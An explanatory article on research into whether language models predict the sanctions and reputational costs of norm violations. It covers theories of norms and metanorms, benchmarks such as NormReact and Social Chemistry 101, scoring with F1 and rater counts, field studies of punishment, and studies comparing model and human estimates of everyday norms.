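# Do language models anticipate the sanctions and reputational costs of breaking social norms?

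## What does it mean to anticipate a sanction, and how does that differ from knowing a norm?

A social norm is a shared and mostly unwritten rule about how members of a group should behave. When somebody breaks one, other people can scold them, gossip, keep their distance, or complain to somebody with the power to punish. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal about norms from their training text, and developers then train them further to answer in ways that people find acceptable. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that work on aligning AI systems with human values has mostly dealt with what is and is not acceptable. Knowing a norm is different from knowing what happens after somebody breaks it, including who reacts, how strongly, and what the violator loses. Researchers have only recently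 begun to measure whether models have this second kind of knowledge.

In one of that paper's examples, a coworker takes credit for another person's work. Suppose Tom presents a market analysis to his department as his own while Anita, who wrote it, sits in the room with four teammates and their manager. This raises at least five questions.

- Did Tom do something wrong? Judging whether an act is acceptable is norm recognition.
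- What would the other people in the room do about it? Answering means predicting enforcement. Researchers call the pattern of what observers would in fact do a descriptive metanorm.
- What should they do? The standard here is an injunctive metanorm. Whoever answers is judging right and wrong again, except that the conduct under judgment now belongs to the onlookers.
- Would one particular teammate, a third party who saw the violation but is not its victim, punish Tom? That is enforcement itself.
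- Would the thought of all this have stopped Tom? That is being moved by the prospect of a sanction.

Almost everybody would say that Tom did wrong, but we can infer very little from that agreement about whether or how they would sanction him. In *Social Sanctions in Response to Injunctive Norm Violations*, a review of the psychology literature, Douglas, Holley and colleagues report that people often overestimate their own willingness to confront a violator. People also express a stronger desire to punish violators they know less well, yet say they are more likely to act against acquaintances than against strangers.

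Predictions about other people can also be wrong. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2005), describes a study from the early 1970s in which researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Refusing to rent is a way of punishing couples for living together unmarried, so the landlords expected many others to impose a sanction that none of them said they would impose themselves. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others think or would do.

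Engineers who build artificial agents subject to norms have had to program these abilities separately. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such design, EMIL-A, which has separate modules for recognising, adopting, complying with and enforcing norms.

### Norms, sanctions and reputations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. A sanction is a reaction that imposes a cost on someone for breaking such a rule, though some authors also count praise and other rewards as positive sanctions. Formal sanctions, such as a fine or a report to the personnel department, go through an institution. Informal sanctions, such as gossip, confrontation and avoidance,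 come from ordinary people. Offices have both, and Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, holds that although contracts regulate employment formally, informal pressures such as concern for one's reputation usually have more influence.

A reputational cost is what Tom loses because others think worse of him and later treat him accordingly. Anita stops sharing drafts or a teammate picks someone else for the next project, and Tom may never be told why. Breaking a norm does not always lead to this loss. In studies about travellers and train tickets with German and Dutch participants, *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* finds that sanctions can keep violators from gaining power in the eyes of observers. If nobody punishes a violator, observers may therefore see him as more powerful than before.

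Part of the penalty for breaking a norm is the violator's own shame, guilt or embarrassment. Psychologists call it self-regulation when these emotions control conduct, and other-regulation when other people's anger, contempt or disgust does.

### Bicchieri's account of what a norm is

Bicchieri, who co-wrote *Beyond Right and Wrong*, defines social norms in terms of beliefs and preferences, and research on language models often refers to her definition. In *The Rules We Live By*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a type of situation, and prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that those others want them to conform and may reward or punish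 them.

So the preference is conditional. If Tom has watched his colleagues credit one another for years, and believes they think he owes them the same, he may prefer to name Anita even if it reduces his bonus. If he moves to an office where everyone uses each other's slides without credit, that preference may vanish, even though his private opinion of credit-stealing hasn't changed. The beliefs that count are about the reference network, the people whose opinions matter to the person deciding. Tom's includes his manager but not the passengers on his train home.

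This definition mentions sanctions only in one optional clause, as something that others "may" do. Bicchieri says that social norms may go entirely unenforced. Douglas and colleagues disagree. They define what they call an injunctive norm by its sanctions, so no such norm exists where transgressions go unpunished. Bicchieri does count the guilt and shame evoked by the mere thought of transgression as a kind of internal sanction, which narrows the dispute. The dispute still affects what a person, or a language model, can infer from knowing a norm. On the view of Douglas and colleagues, anyone who recognises that credit-stealing breaks a norm can infer that some punishment will follow, while on Bicchieri's view they cannot. Neither view lets them infer who will punish the transgressor or how severely.

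### Metanorms

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why people punish norm violators when doing so is unpleasant and sometimes risky. He used a computer simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. His solution was the metanorm, a norm of punishing people who ignore violations, which gives them a reason to act. *The evolution of metanorms*, a later replication and extension of the model, generally supports his results, but not his speculation that punishment of violators and punishment of those who fail to punish have to be linked.

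Researchers now mostly use "metanorm" more broadly, for any shared expectation about how people respond, or ought to respond, when somebody breaks a norm. A metanorm can therefore also call for restraint. For example, "Don't make a scene in front of the client" protects Tom at least while the client is present.

### The expected cost of a violation

Anticipating sanctions can be put as simple arithmetic. For each person who might react, take the probability of the reaction and multiply it by what the reaction would cost the violator, then add up the results:

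expected social cost = Σ p_i × c_i

Here p_i is the probability that reactor i responds and c_i is the cost of that response. If one person might react in several ways, each way gets its own term. People can only react to what they find out about, so p_i is the chance that i learns of the act times the chance that i responds once they know. Designers of artificial agents have used the same idea. Yan and colleagues describe agents that weigh whether to comply based on the cost of a violation and the probability of detection.

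Two predictors, A and B, consider Tom's case. Both are certain that he did wrong, and they agree on how much each reaction would hurt him. The numbers in the table are invented, and the harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| Reaction | Cost to Tom | Probability, A | Expected cost, A | Probability, B | Expected cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anita confronts him | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Each of four teammates gossips about him | 5 each | 0.8 each | 16 | 0.3 each | 6 |
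| The manager gives his next good project to someone else | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Someone reports him to the personnel department | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total | | | 75 | | 15 |

A's total for the expected sanctions against Tom is five times B's. Yet A and B would get identical scores on a test that covered only whether Tom's act was wrong. The formal report contributes the most to A's total, though even A thinks it probably won't happen. This is typical of such sums, because rare but severe reactions add a lot to the total. If B raised the probability of a report from 1% to 10% and changed nothing else, B's total would rise from 15 to 24.

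The sum holds even when one reaction depends on another (a teammate may gossip because Anita confronted Tom), but it simplifies by assuming that the reactions' costs add up. The fourth colleague to hear the story may do little further damage, and being shunned by an entire team may be more than four times as bad as being shunned by one person. A person who can do the sum need not act on it. Bicchieri objects that people mostly follow norms as default rules, without calculating, and that weighing only sanctions leaves out what others do.

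### Why enforcement varies when the wrong does not

People react differently to the same act by Tom because each of them decides how to react, and each has something to lose. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) says that known violations typically provoke anger, condemnation and blame, but that these attitudes only sometimes lead to punishment.

Part of the variation comes from standing, or whose business the violation is. Douglas and colleagues report that bystanders are more likely to step in when the violation affects them personally or when they feel responsible for the norm, and that third parties punish less harshly than people directly affected. Anita has standing to complain, but a teammate who had no part in the analysis may feel that complaining is up to Anita. Additional bystanders also lower the chance that any one of them acts, so doubling the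 audience does not double the sanction Tom should expect.

The expected response to a violation also depends on social distance, which researchers divide into strong ties (family and close friends), weak ties (coworkers and acquaintances) and strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked American raters how people at each distance would respond to everyday violations, inaction made up 22% of the responses for strong ties, 38% for weak ties and 60% for strangers.

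Enforcing a norm also carries risks for the enforcer. Violators may retaliate, and onlookers may see a harsh rebuke over a small matter as impolite and turn against the person who delivered it. The risk depends on who is speaking. Douglas and colleagues cite findings that people evaluate women less positively than men for calling out sexist comments. They also report that harm to others makes bystanders angrier and so more likely to act, but that people fear a backlash more when the violation is more severe. This makes it hard to predict enforcement from the severity of a violation alone.

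### What people in 57 countries consider an appropriate response

The largest body of evidence on metanorms comes from *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 22,863 students and non-students, using convenience samples that may not represent their countries. Participants read or watched ten scenarios. In one, somebody depleted a common resource. In four, somebody behaved in a way that was out of place, such as wearing headphones at a funeral. In the other five, somebody responded, possibly excessively, to another person's conduct. Participants rated how appropriate each act was, then how appropriate it would be to respond by making an angry remark, gossiping, avoiding the person in future, or doing nothing.

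Knowing how wrong people consider an act helps predict whether they will approve of sanctioning it. In practically every country studied, the less appropriate people found an act, the more appropriate they found sanctioning it. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.77 for verbal confrontation and −0.67 for gossip, but only −0.39 for avoidance.

Doing nothing was still rated the most appropriate response in 31 of the 57 countries, and verbal confrontation in the other 26. Averaged over all countries, doing nothing scored 2.67 on a scale from 0 to 5, verbal confrontation 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoidance 2.02. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that metanorms often do not require bystanders to punish, which is hard to reconcile with Axelrod's account, in which onlookers must punish or face punishment. They rightly limit this conclusion to relatively minor violations, because inaction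 lost approval as the acts got worse. Stealing Anita's analysis is probably worse than wearing headphones at a funeral, so the conclusion may not apply to it.

Countries also differ in which sanctions they approve of. Gossip tends to be more acceptable in richer countries and in countries where physical confrontation and avoidance are less acceptable. A predictor that assumes societies differ only in strictness will therefore get the form of the sanction wrong even when the overall severity is about right.

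These ratings all concern what people should do. The survey also asked participants how often they themselves used confrontation, avoidance and talking to others. Across countries, the correlations between approval of a sanction and its reported use ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. Knowing which sanctions a society approves of therefore helps predict how its members respond to violations, but leaves much unexplained.

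### Base models and alignment training

A language model could get its expectations about sanctions from either of two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. In alignment training, developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that human raters or a written set of principles favour, which produces an aligned model. The collection of writing may contain far more outrage than restraint, since people seldom write about occasions when nobody reacted, and alignment training may reward firm moral verdicts. Rai and colleagues mention both as possible reasons why a model might expect too much punishment, but they tested only aligned models, so they could not separate the effects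 of the two stages.

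## How is the prediction of sanctions tested on moral-reasoning benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, against which researchers score a model. Most benchmarks on morality ask whether an act is acceptable, so they test norm recognition. To test enforcement prediction, researchers also need reference answers about how people react to a violation, which are harder to obtain. A few datasets from 2018 onwards include such answers, and Rai and colleagues built one of them, NormReact, specifically to test enforcement prediction.

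### What earlier datasets asked

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* to capture common sense rather than norms. They paid crowdworkers to write down what typically comes before and after each of about 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX calls the police". The answers fall under nine relations, three of which cover how other people feel, what they want to do next and what happens to them. Another covers how people would describe whoever acted, which is about as close as the early datasets came to reputation. Somebody who calls the police, for example, is described as "lawful" and "responsible".

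Neural networks trained on ATOMIC were worst at predicting how an event affects people other than the person who acted. Human judges accepted 64% to 72% of the feelings that the networks attributed to the person who acted, but only 23% to 36% of their predictions about everyone else. The set-up may explain some of that gap, because the networks had to give ten answers for every relation, whereas crowdworkers could say that an event affected nobody else.

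A year later Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, turned these events into 37,588 multiple-choice questions. About 29% ask what somebody will want to do next, and 21% ask how somebody will feel. In one, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't reach them, and the right answer is that Carson feels grateful. Most of the test is about the protagonist, though. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) classifies only three of SocialIQA's nine question types as about other participants. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues also discarded any question on which checkers reached no majority. That is sensible for a test with one right answer per question, but a test of enforcement prediction has to keep those cases, because people often disagree about whether a violation will lead to a sanction.

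*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) introduced norms to these benchmarks. It contains 104,000 everyday situations, mostly from an advice column, a corpus of short stories, and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and annotated the rules with twelve attributes. Two of the attributes bear on sanctions. One is whether the act is legal, and the other, "cultural pressure", ranges from strong pressure against an act, through acts that are up to the individual, to strong pressure in favour.

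Forbes and colleagues found that pressure differs from moral judgment. People judged some acts good or bad but felt no pressure about them, and they felt strong pressure about some morally neutral acts. However, the annotation doesn't record what form the pressure takes or who applies it. Strong pressure against running the blender could mean a note under the door or a call to the landlord, and it could come from the flat below or from the whole building.

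Each of the 12,000 stories in *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, James lets his border collie run off the leash. The dog jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control, so the dataset does contain a threat of a formal sanction.

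The crowdworkers nearly always gave bad acts bad endings. A classifier given both an action and its consequence identified whether the action was moral 98% to 99% of the time, which it could do just by detecting whether the story ended well. It is doubtful that real sanctions follow this pattern, since people in the 57-country survey by Eriksson and colleagues often thought it best to do nothing, although Emelin and colleagues argue that the pattern is mostly true to life. A model trained on these stories would learn that violations end up hurting the violator, with hardly any examples of people doing nothing in response. Models that wrote their own consequences also did worse on immoral acts. Human judges rated the plausibility of one model's consequences at an average of 0.85 out of 1 for moral acts and 0.68 for immoral acts.

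*Scruples* (2020) also tests judgments of who was in the wrong, but it preserves disagreement among the people judging. It pairs 32,766 anecdotes from Reddit with 626,714 verdicts from other users, and its scores estimate how likely a member of the community is to hold each opinion. Testing a forecast such as "three in ten colleagues would gossip" would likewise require reference answers that show how people's responses are divided.

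ETHICS, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and Delphi, a model by Liwei Jiang and colleagues that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions, both deal with whether behaviour is acceptable. In *SocialGaze*, Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) also had models judge acceptability, for example whether it is acceptable to ask the neighbours to keep their pets indoors at night. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) does include sanctions, such as a bystander gently advising or scolding a violator, and even the punishment of people who fail to punish. But these sanctions are already part of the scenes given to the model, so it never has to predict one.

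| Dataset | What it asks | What it holds on reactions |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | What comes before and after an event? | Others' feelings, wishes and experiences, mostly after ordinary events |
| Social IQa | Why did someone act, and what follows? | The same, with one right answer per question |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Which rule applies, and how do people judge the act? | One rating of social pressure, and legality |
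| Moral Stories | How do a moral and an immoral way to the same goal turn out? | One consequence per act, nearly always bad for immoral acts |
| Scruples | Who was in the wrong? | None, but it keeps the spread of verdicts |
| ETHICS, Delphi | Is this acceptable? | None |

None of these datasets varies how close the observer is to the violator or includes separate questions about what observers would do and what they should do.

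### How NormReact works

Rai and colleagues sampled 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101, about 90 for each of five moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They kept a situation only if its rule of thumb condemned the act and applied to the person who did it. They then made a male and a female version of each by swapping names and family relations, for a total of 900 texts. In one pair, James wears his friend's and brother's underwear, and Patricia wears her friend's and sister's.

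The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online panel, and kept 871 after excluding another 38 who failed a quality check. Each rater read three scenarios and answered questions about how inappropriate and how wrong the act was, and how the people involved would feel and react.

The survey lists eight emotions: the three of self-regulation, the three of other-regulation, pride and compassion. Pride is included because a violator may be proud of having stood up for something, and compassion because an observer may feel sorry for somebody under strain. Raters judged these emotions for the violator and for observers at three social distances (strong ties, weak ties and strangers).

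The behaviour questions also have eight options: do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally, confront them physically, inform an authority, stay away from them, praise them, or celebrate. For each of the three distances, raters chose once for what an observer would do and once for what an observer should do, giving six behavioural judgments per scenario.

Although every scenario broke some crowdworker's rule of thumb, human raters found only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. So when they predicted that no one would act, it was probably sometimes because they saw nothing to punish. A model that predicts a sanction in such a case may have misjudged the norm rather than its enforcement. The survey also includes a question about wrongness, so researchers can check which mistake the model made.

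Raters also expected strangers to feel the most hostile but confront the norm-breaker least, so inferring the sanction from the emotion would give the wrong answer here. Anger, contempt and disgust accounted for 47% of the emotions that raters expected from strong ties and 65% of those they expected from strangers. Confrontation accounted for 35% of the responses they expected from strong ties, 12.5% from weak ties and 8% from strangers. Raters also said that people would gossip but shouldn't.

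For scoring, Rai and colleagues reduce all this to three yes-or-no tasks: whether the violator will feel shame, guilt or embarrassment; whether an observer will feel anger, contempt or disgust; and whether an observer will impose any sanction. Gossip, both kinds of confrontation, informing an authority and staying away count as sanctions, while doing nothing, praising and celebrating do not.

The researchers call this deliberately conservative because it gives models the easiest version of the problem. It also discards most of what determines the harm to the violator. In the invented figures for Tom, a report to the personnel department did him 20 times as much harm as a teammate's gossip, but both count as the same answer on this task. A violator whom everyone ignores and one whom everyone cheers also both get "no sanction". Gerben van Kleef and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish between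 observers who oppose a violator, acquiesce, or actively support them, according to a summary of their review by AICE, an emotion research centre at the University of Amsterdam.

### One scenario, from survey to label

Suppose three people rate the version with James and the underwear. The scenario is from NormReact, but the answers below are invented.

| Observer | Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority label |
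|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tie | Would | Confront verbally | Do nothing | Gossip | Sanction |
| Strong tie | Should | Confront verbally | Confront verbally | Do nothing | Sanction |
| Weak tie | Would | Gossip | Do nothing | Stay away | Sanction |
| Weak tie | Should | Do nothing | Do nothing | Confront verbally | No sanction |
| Stranger | Would | Do nothing | Do nothing | Stay away | No sanction |
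| Stranger | Should | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | No sanction |

If two of the three raters also expect James to be embarrassed, the label for self-regulation is "yes". The researchers give a model the same survey items, without assigning it a persona, and convert its answers in the same way. If the model predicts that a coworker will confront James, it gets the point for weak ties, even though all three raters predicted something else. Predicting that a stranger will gossip about him counts as a false positive.

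The example also shows some limits of the labels. James's brother and friend are strong ties, but they also own the underwear he is wearing, so a label for strong ties can mix the reactions of victims with those of third parties. A stranger, meanwhile, seems unlikely to find out. NormReact covers the reactions of people who already know, so it leaves out the part of p_i in the formula for expected social cost that depends on discovery.

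The share of raters who choose a sanction also can't stand in for the rest of p_i. If all three raters think a coworker is 60% likely to gossip, each may choose gossip as the most likely response. The result then looks unanimous, even though every rater sees a 40% chance that the coworker won't gossip.

### Precision, recall and F1

Rai and colleagues score the yes-or-no tasks with three standard measures. Precision is the share of predicted sanctions that the labels confirm, and recall is the share of labelled sanctions that the model predicted. F1 combines them into a single number:

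F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for very low precision with perfect recall.

Three predictors might each judge 100 scenarios, 30 of which are labeled "sanction". The first often predicts punishment, the second rarely does, and the third always answers "sanction" without reading the scenario.

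| Predictor | Sanctions predicted | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 45 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Reluctant | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Always "sanction" | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The first two predictors have the same F1 score, but the quick one wrongly predicts 18 sanctions and misses 3, while the reluctant one wrongly predicts 2 and misses 12. Someone who asked the quick predictor whether to admit a mistake would often be warned of a sanction that wouldn't follow, and someone who asked the reluctant one would sometimes be sanctioned without warning. Rai and colleagues also point out that models with similar F1 scores can implement very different social policies, and they suggest that later work should weight the two kinds of error differently.

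F1 also doesn't directly count correct predictions that nothing will happen, which is a drawback on a benchmark where that is so often the right answer. The quick predictor is right on 79 of the 100 scenarios and the reluctant one on 86, but F1 doesn't reflect this difference at all.

The scores also depend on how common sanctions are. If inaction were as common in the labels as in the raters' responses (22% for strong ties, 38% for weak ties and 60% for strangers), the predictor that always answers "sanction" would get an F1 of at most 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57 respectively. So when a real model's F1 falls with distance from the violator, some of the fall may occur because strangers sanction less often, not because their sanctions are harder to understand.

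### How many people stand behind each label

NormReact has 2,613 ratings, three from each of 871 raters. That averages 5.8 for each of the 450 scenarios, or 2.9 for each of the 900 gendered versions. The researchers say they made sure at least three people rated each scenario. If this minimum applied to each version separately, excluding the 38 raters must have left some versions with fewer than three. They found no robust evidence of gender differences, which is a reasonable argument for pooling the two versions and treating each label as the view of about six people.

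Six raters is still not many when people disagree, and the researchers describe the agreement between them as moderate. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, each with 50 annotators. The median anecdote in *Scruples* has eight verdicts.

To put model scores in context, Rai and colleagues calculate what they call a human ceiling. They treat each rater's yes-or-no answer as a prediction and compare it with the majority answer of the other raters for that scenario. In the invented answers for James's coworker, two raters expected a sanction and one did not. The one who expected no sanction is counted as wrong, because both of the others disagree. For each of the other two, the remaining votes are split one to one, so there is no majority. With only three raters, the ceiling depends heavily on how the researchers treat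 ties.

Some arithmetic shows how much the number of raters matters. Let q be the share of all Americans who would expect a sanction in a given scenario, and suppose that raters are a random sample of them. The chance that a majority of three raters expects a sanction is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is 0.65 when q is 0.6. Now write M for the chance that a majority of the other raters expects a sanction. One rater agrees with that majority with probability

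q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The table gives the results for one scenario that divides people and one on which they mostly agree, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| | 60% expect a sanction | 90% expect a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Label from 3 raters matches the majority of the public | 65% | 97% |
| Label from 6 raters does | 68% | 99% |
| Label from 50 raters does | 92% | almost 100% |
| One of 3 raters agrees with the rest | 52% | 82% |
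| One of 6 raters does | 54% | 89% |
| One of 50 raters does | 58% | 90% |

On the divided scenario, a label from six raters doesn't match the public's view almost a third of the time. No model could score close to 100% on such labels, however well it predicted what the public thinks.

"Ceiling" is also a misleading name, because a model could score well above it. A model that always predicted the public's majority view would match the six-rater label 68% of the time, while a single rater agrees with the others only 54% of the time. The model would score higher because it predicts the majority view, while each rater gives only their own opinion. The human figure still shows how well an ordinary individual does at the task, but a model that reaches it may have plenty of room to improve.

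Rai and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals around the human figure. Those intervals describe an average over hundreds of scenarios, which can be stable even if many individual labels are unreliable. The overall proportions in NormReact are therefore more trustworthy than its individual labels. The finding that models expect more punishment than people do is based largely on these proportions, so having few raters per scenario does little to weaken it. There is much more reason to doubt a difference of a few points in F1 between two models.

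### What people predict and what people do

NormReact's reference answers come from people imagining a scene, so adding raters would improve the estimate of what Americans expect from one another without showing whether those expectations are right. People get such predictions wrong, as the Oregon landlords did.

Diaries are one way to get closer to what people actually do. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) texted 257 Dutch adults a survey every evening for two weeks. It asked whether anyone had wronged them or somebody else that day, and how they had responded. Participants reported about 1,500 violations. They had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted them in 35.4% and avoided them in 34.8%, sometimes responding in more than one way. In follow-up surveys one to two weeks after the violations, gossip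 was still the most common response, at 45.4%.

The diaries support one expectation of NormReact's raters, that confrontation comes mainly from strong ties, and gossip and avoidance from weak ones. The researchers measured how much participants valued an offender by asking how much money they would give up for the offender to receive €10. The more participants valued the offender, the more likely they were to confront them and the less likely to gossip about or avoid them.

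The diaries also suggest that the yes-or-no tasks miss an important difference between kinds of punishment. The more morally wrong participants considered a violation, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender and keep away, but the less likely they were to confront the offender. The tasks count all of these responses as "sanction", so they don't capture this shift from open to hidden punishment. NormReact's second task also loses a difference between emotions, because it puts anger and disgust in one category. In the diaries, anger went with more punishment of every kind, while disgust went more with gossip and avoidance than with confrontation.

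Wanting to punish doesn't reliably predict punishing either. Molho and colleagues found that victims and onlookers felt similar urges to punish, but victims were much more likely to act on them, especially by confronting the offender. If NormReact's raters predict behaviour from how they imagine they would feel on seeing a violation, they will overestimate how much third parties punish.

These are still self-reports, and participants who saw several violations in a day described the one that mattered most to them. The researchers add that keeping a diary may have made people more alert to violations and readier to intervene. So the percentages are probably too high for violations in general and can't be used to check NormReact's numbers directly.

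*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment at two train stations in Cologne. Actors threw either an empty coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish onto the platform in front of a passenger who was standing alone. Of the 404 passengers, 14.9% of those who saw the cup and 14.4% of those who saw the bag told the litterer off or asked her to pick it up. Other passengers, surveyed at the same stations, said that the person with the bag should get the stronger reprimand. Anyone predicting behaviour from these opinions would have wrongly expected the two rates to differ. Among surveyed passengers who were bothered but would not have spoken up, 54% gave fear of retaliation as their reason for the cup and 67% for the bag.

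In half of the trials the actor also dropped some books a few seconds later. About 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 43% in an earlier experiment at the same place without any littering. Roughly three in ten passengers seem to have withheld help they would otherwise have given, while only 9% of passengers in these trials said anything to her. An onlooker, and perhaps the actor herself, would have seen most of this punishment as people minding their own business. NormReact has no option for withheld help, and a rater who imagined the scene might well have chosen "do nothing".

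The best reason to think people's predictions are too harsh comes from *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a tweet about a contentious political topic and asked how outraged they had felt when writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In all three studies, the guesses averaged about 0.6 points above the writers' own reports on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness in the same way, and those who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that the data for these three studies mistakenly included duplicated observations, but that the results still held after he corrected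 the error.

These results concern outrage in political tweets, and feeling outraged is different from imposing a sanction. They may also be due as much to writers expressing more outrage than they feel as to readers misjudging them. For confrontation, the Cologne experiment hints that people underestimate enforcement. When no books fell, 20% of lone passengers confronted the litterer, whereas confrontation made up only 8% of the reactions NormReact's raters expected from strangers. This is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different countries and different violations, and a lone passenger can't leave the matter to somebody else, but it is enough to make a general claim that people overestimate enforcement look premature.

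How to interpret a model's score depends on whether the human raters overestimate or underestimate punishment. Rai and colleagues suspect that their raters expect too much punishment, in which case a model that predicts even more is further from reality. But raters could also underestimate punishment they rarely see, such as gossip, and then some of a model's apparent mistakes might be correct. This matters most for gossip, where the gap between models and raters is largest.

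With records of actual enforcement, researchers would not need to ask anyone. Reddit's moderators leave such records when they act against a post, and a code repository by the GitHub user chan0park gathers moderators' comments to train programs that detect norm violations. But removals are formal sanctions by people with authority. A researcher with only the removals could not tell which violations the moderators saw and let pass, or whether other users stopped replying to the poster.

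## How well do models predict sanctions, compared with how well they recognise norms?

Language models estimate how Americans judge everyday behaviour more accurately than almost any individual American does. They seem much less reliable at predicting how people will react to a violation, but researchers have tested the two abilities too differently to tell how large the gap is.

### Recognising everyday norms

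In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and averaged its answers.

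GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the average than that. Later in 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models, which did almost as well.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded to whole numbers |
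|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because participants could only answer in whole numbers. The paper's abstract mixes the two columns. It gives 100% for GPT-4.5 but the whole-number results for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look slightly bigger than it was.

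The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so when one model overestimated how acceptable something was, the others were more likely to do so too. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models picked up mumbling's generally bad reputation and missed that it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. They suspect that books and films show plenty of romance in cinemas but little of how it bothers the people nearby. If so, the models misjudged the norm on kissing because their training text rarely described bystanders' reactions, but the study didn't test this.

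### One rater against an average

Beating every participant is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers asked the models to estimate an average, whereas participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew exactly what other Americans think about reading in church, but disagreed with them, would count as wrong.

In the study, the average rating of a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32, based on about 40 ratings, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points among raters. If their ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a typical person is 1.6 points away from the average, however well they understand the norm. A forecaster who knew American opinion perfectly would be off by only about a quarter of a point, because of sampling error in the measured averages. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is much closer to the perfect forecaster's than to the typical participant's,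 but participants weren't forecasting, which could explain most of its lead over them.

A model is also well placed to estimate averages because it learns from text by a very large number of people, which is closer to the whole crowd's opinions than the single opinion each participant contributes. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who describe language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" for this reason.

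Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, not their personal taste. They acknowledge that giving people and models the same task would be better, and the group did so in a follow-up. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 320 people to estimate the population's average ratings for the same 555 scenarios, and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average human. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked for an average.

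The models' advantage is real, but the follow-up does not show that a model beats everyone. It also found that people's errors differ, so they largely cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Averaging several models helps little because they share their errors. A group of people and a model together did better than either alone.

This success may not extend beyond the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.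 They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

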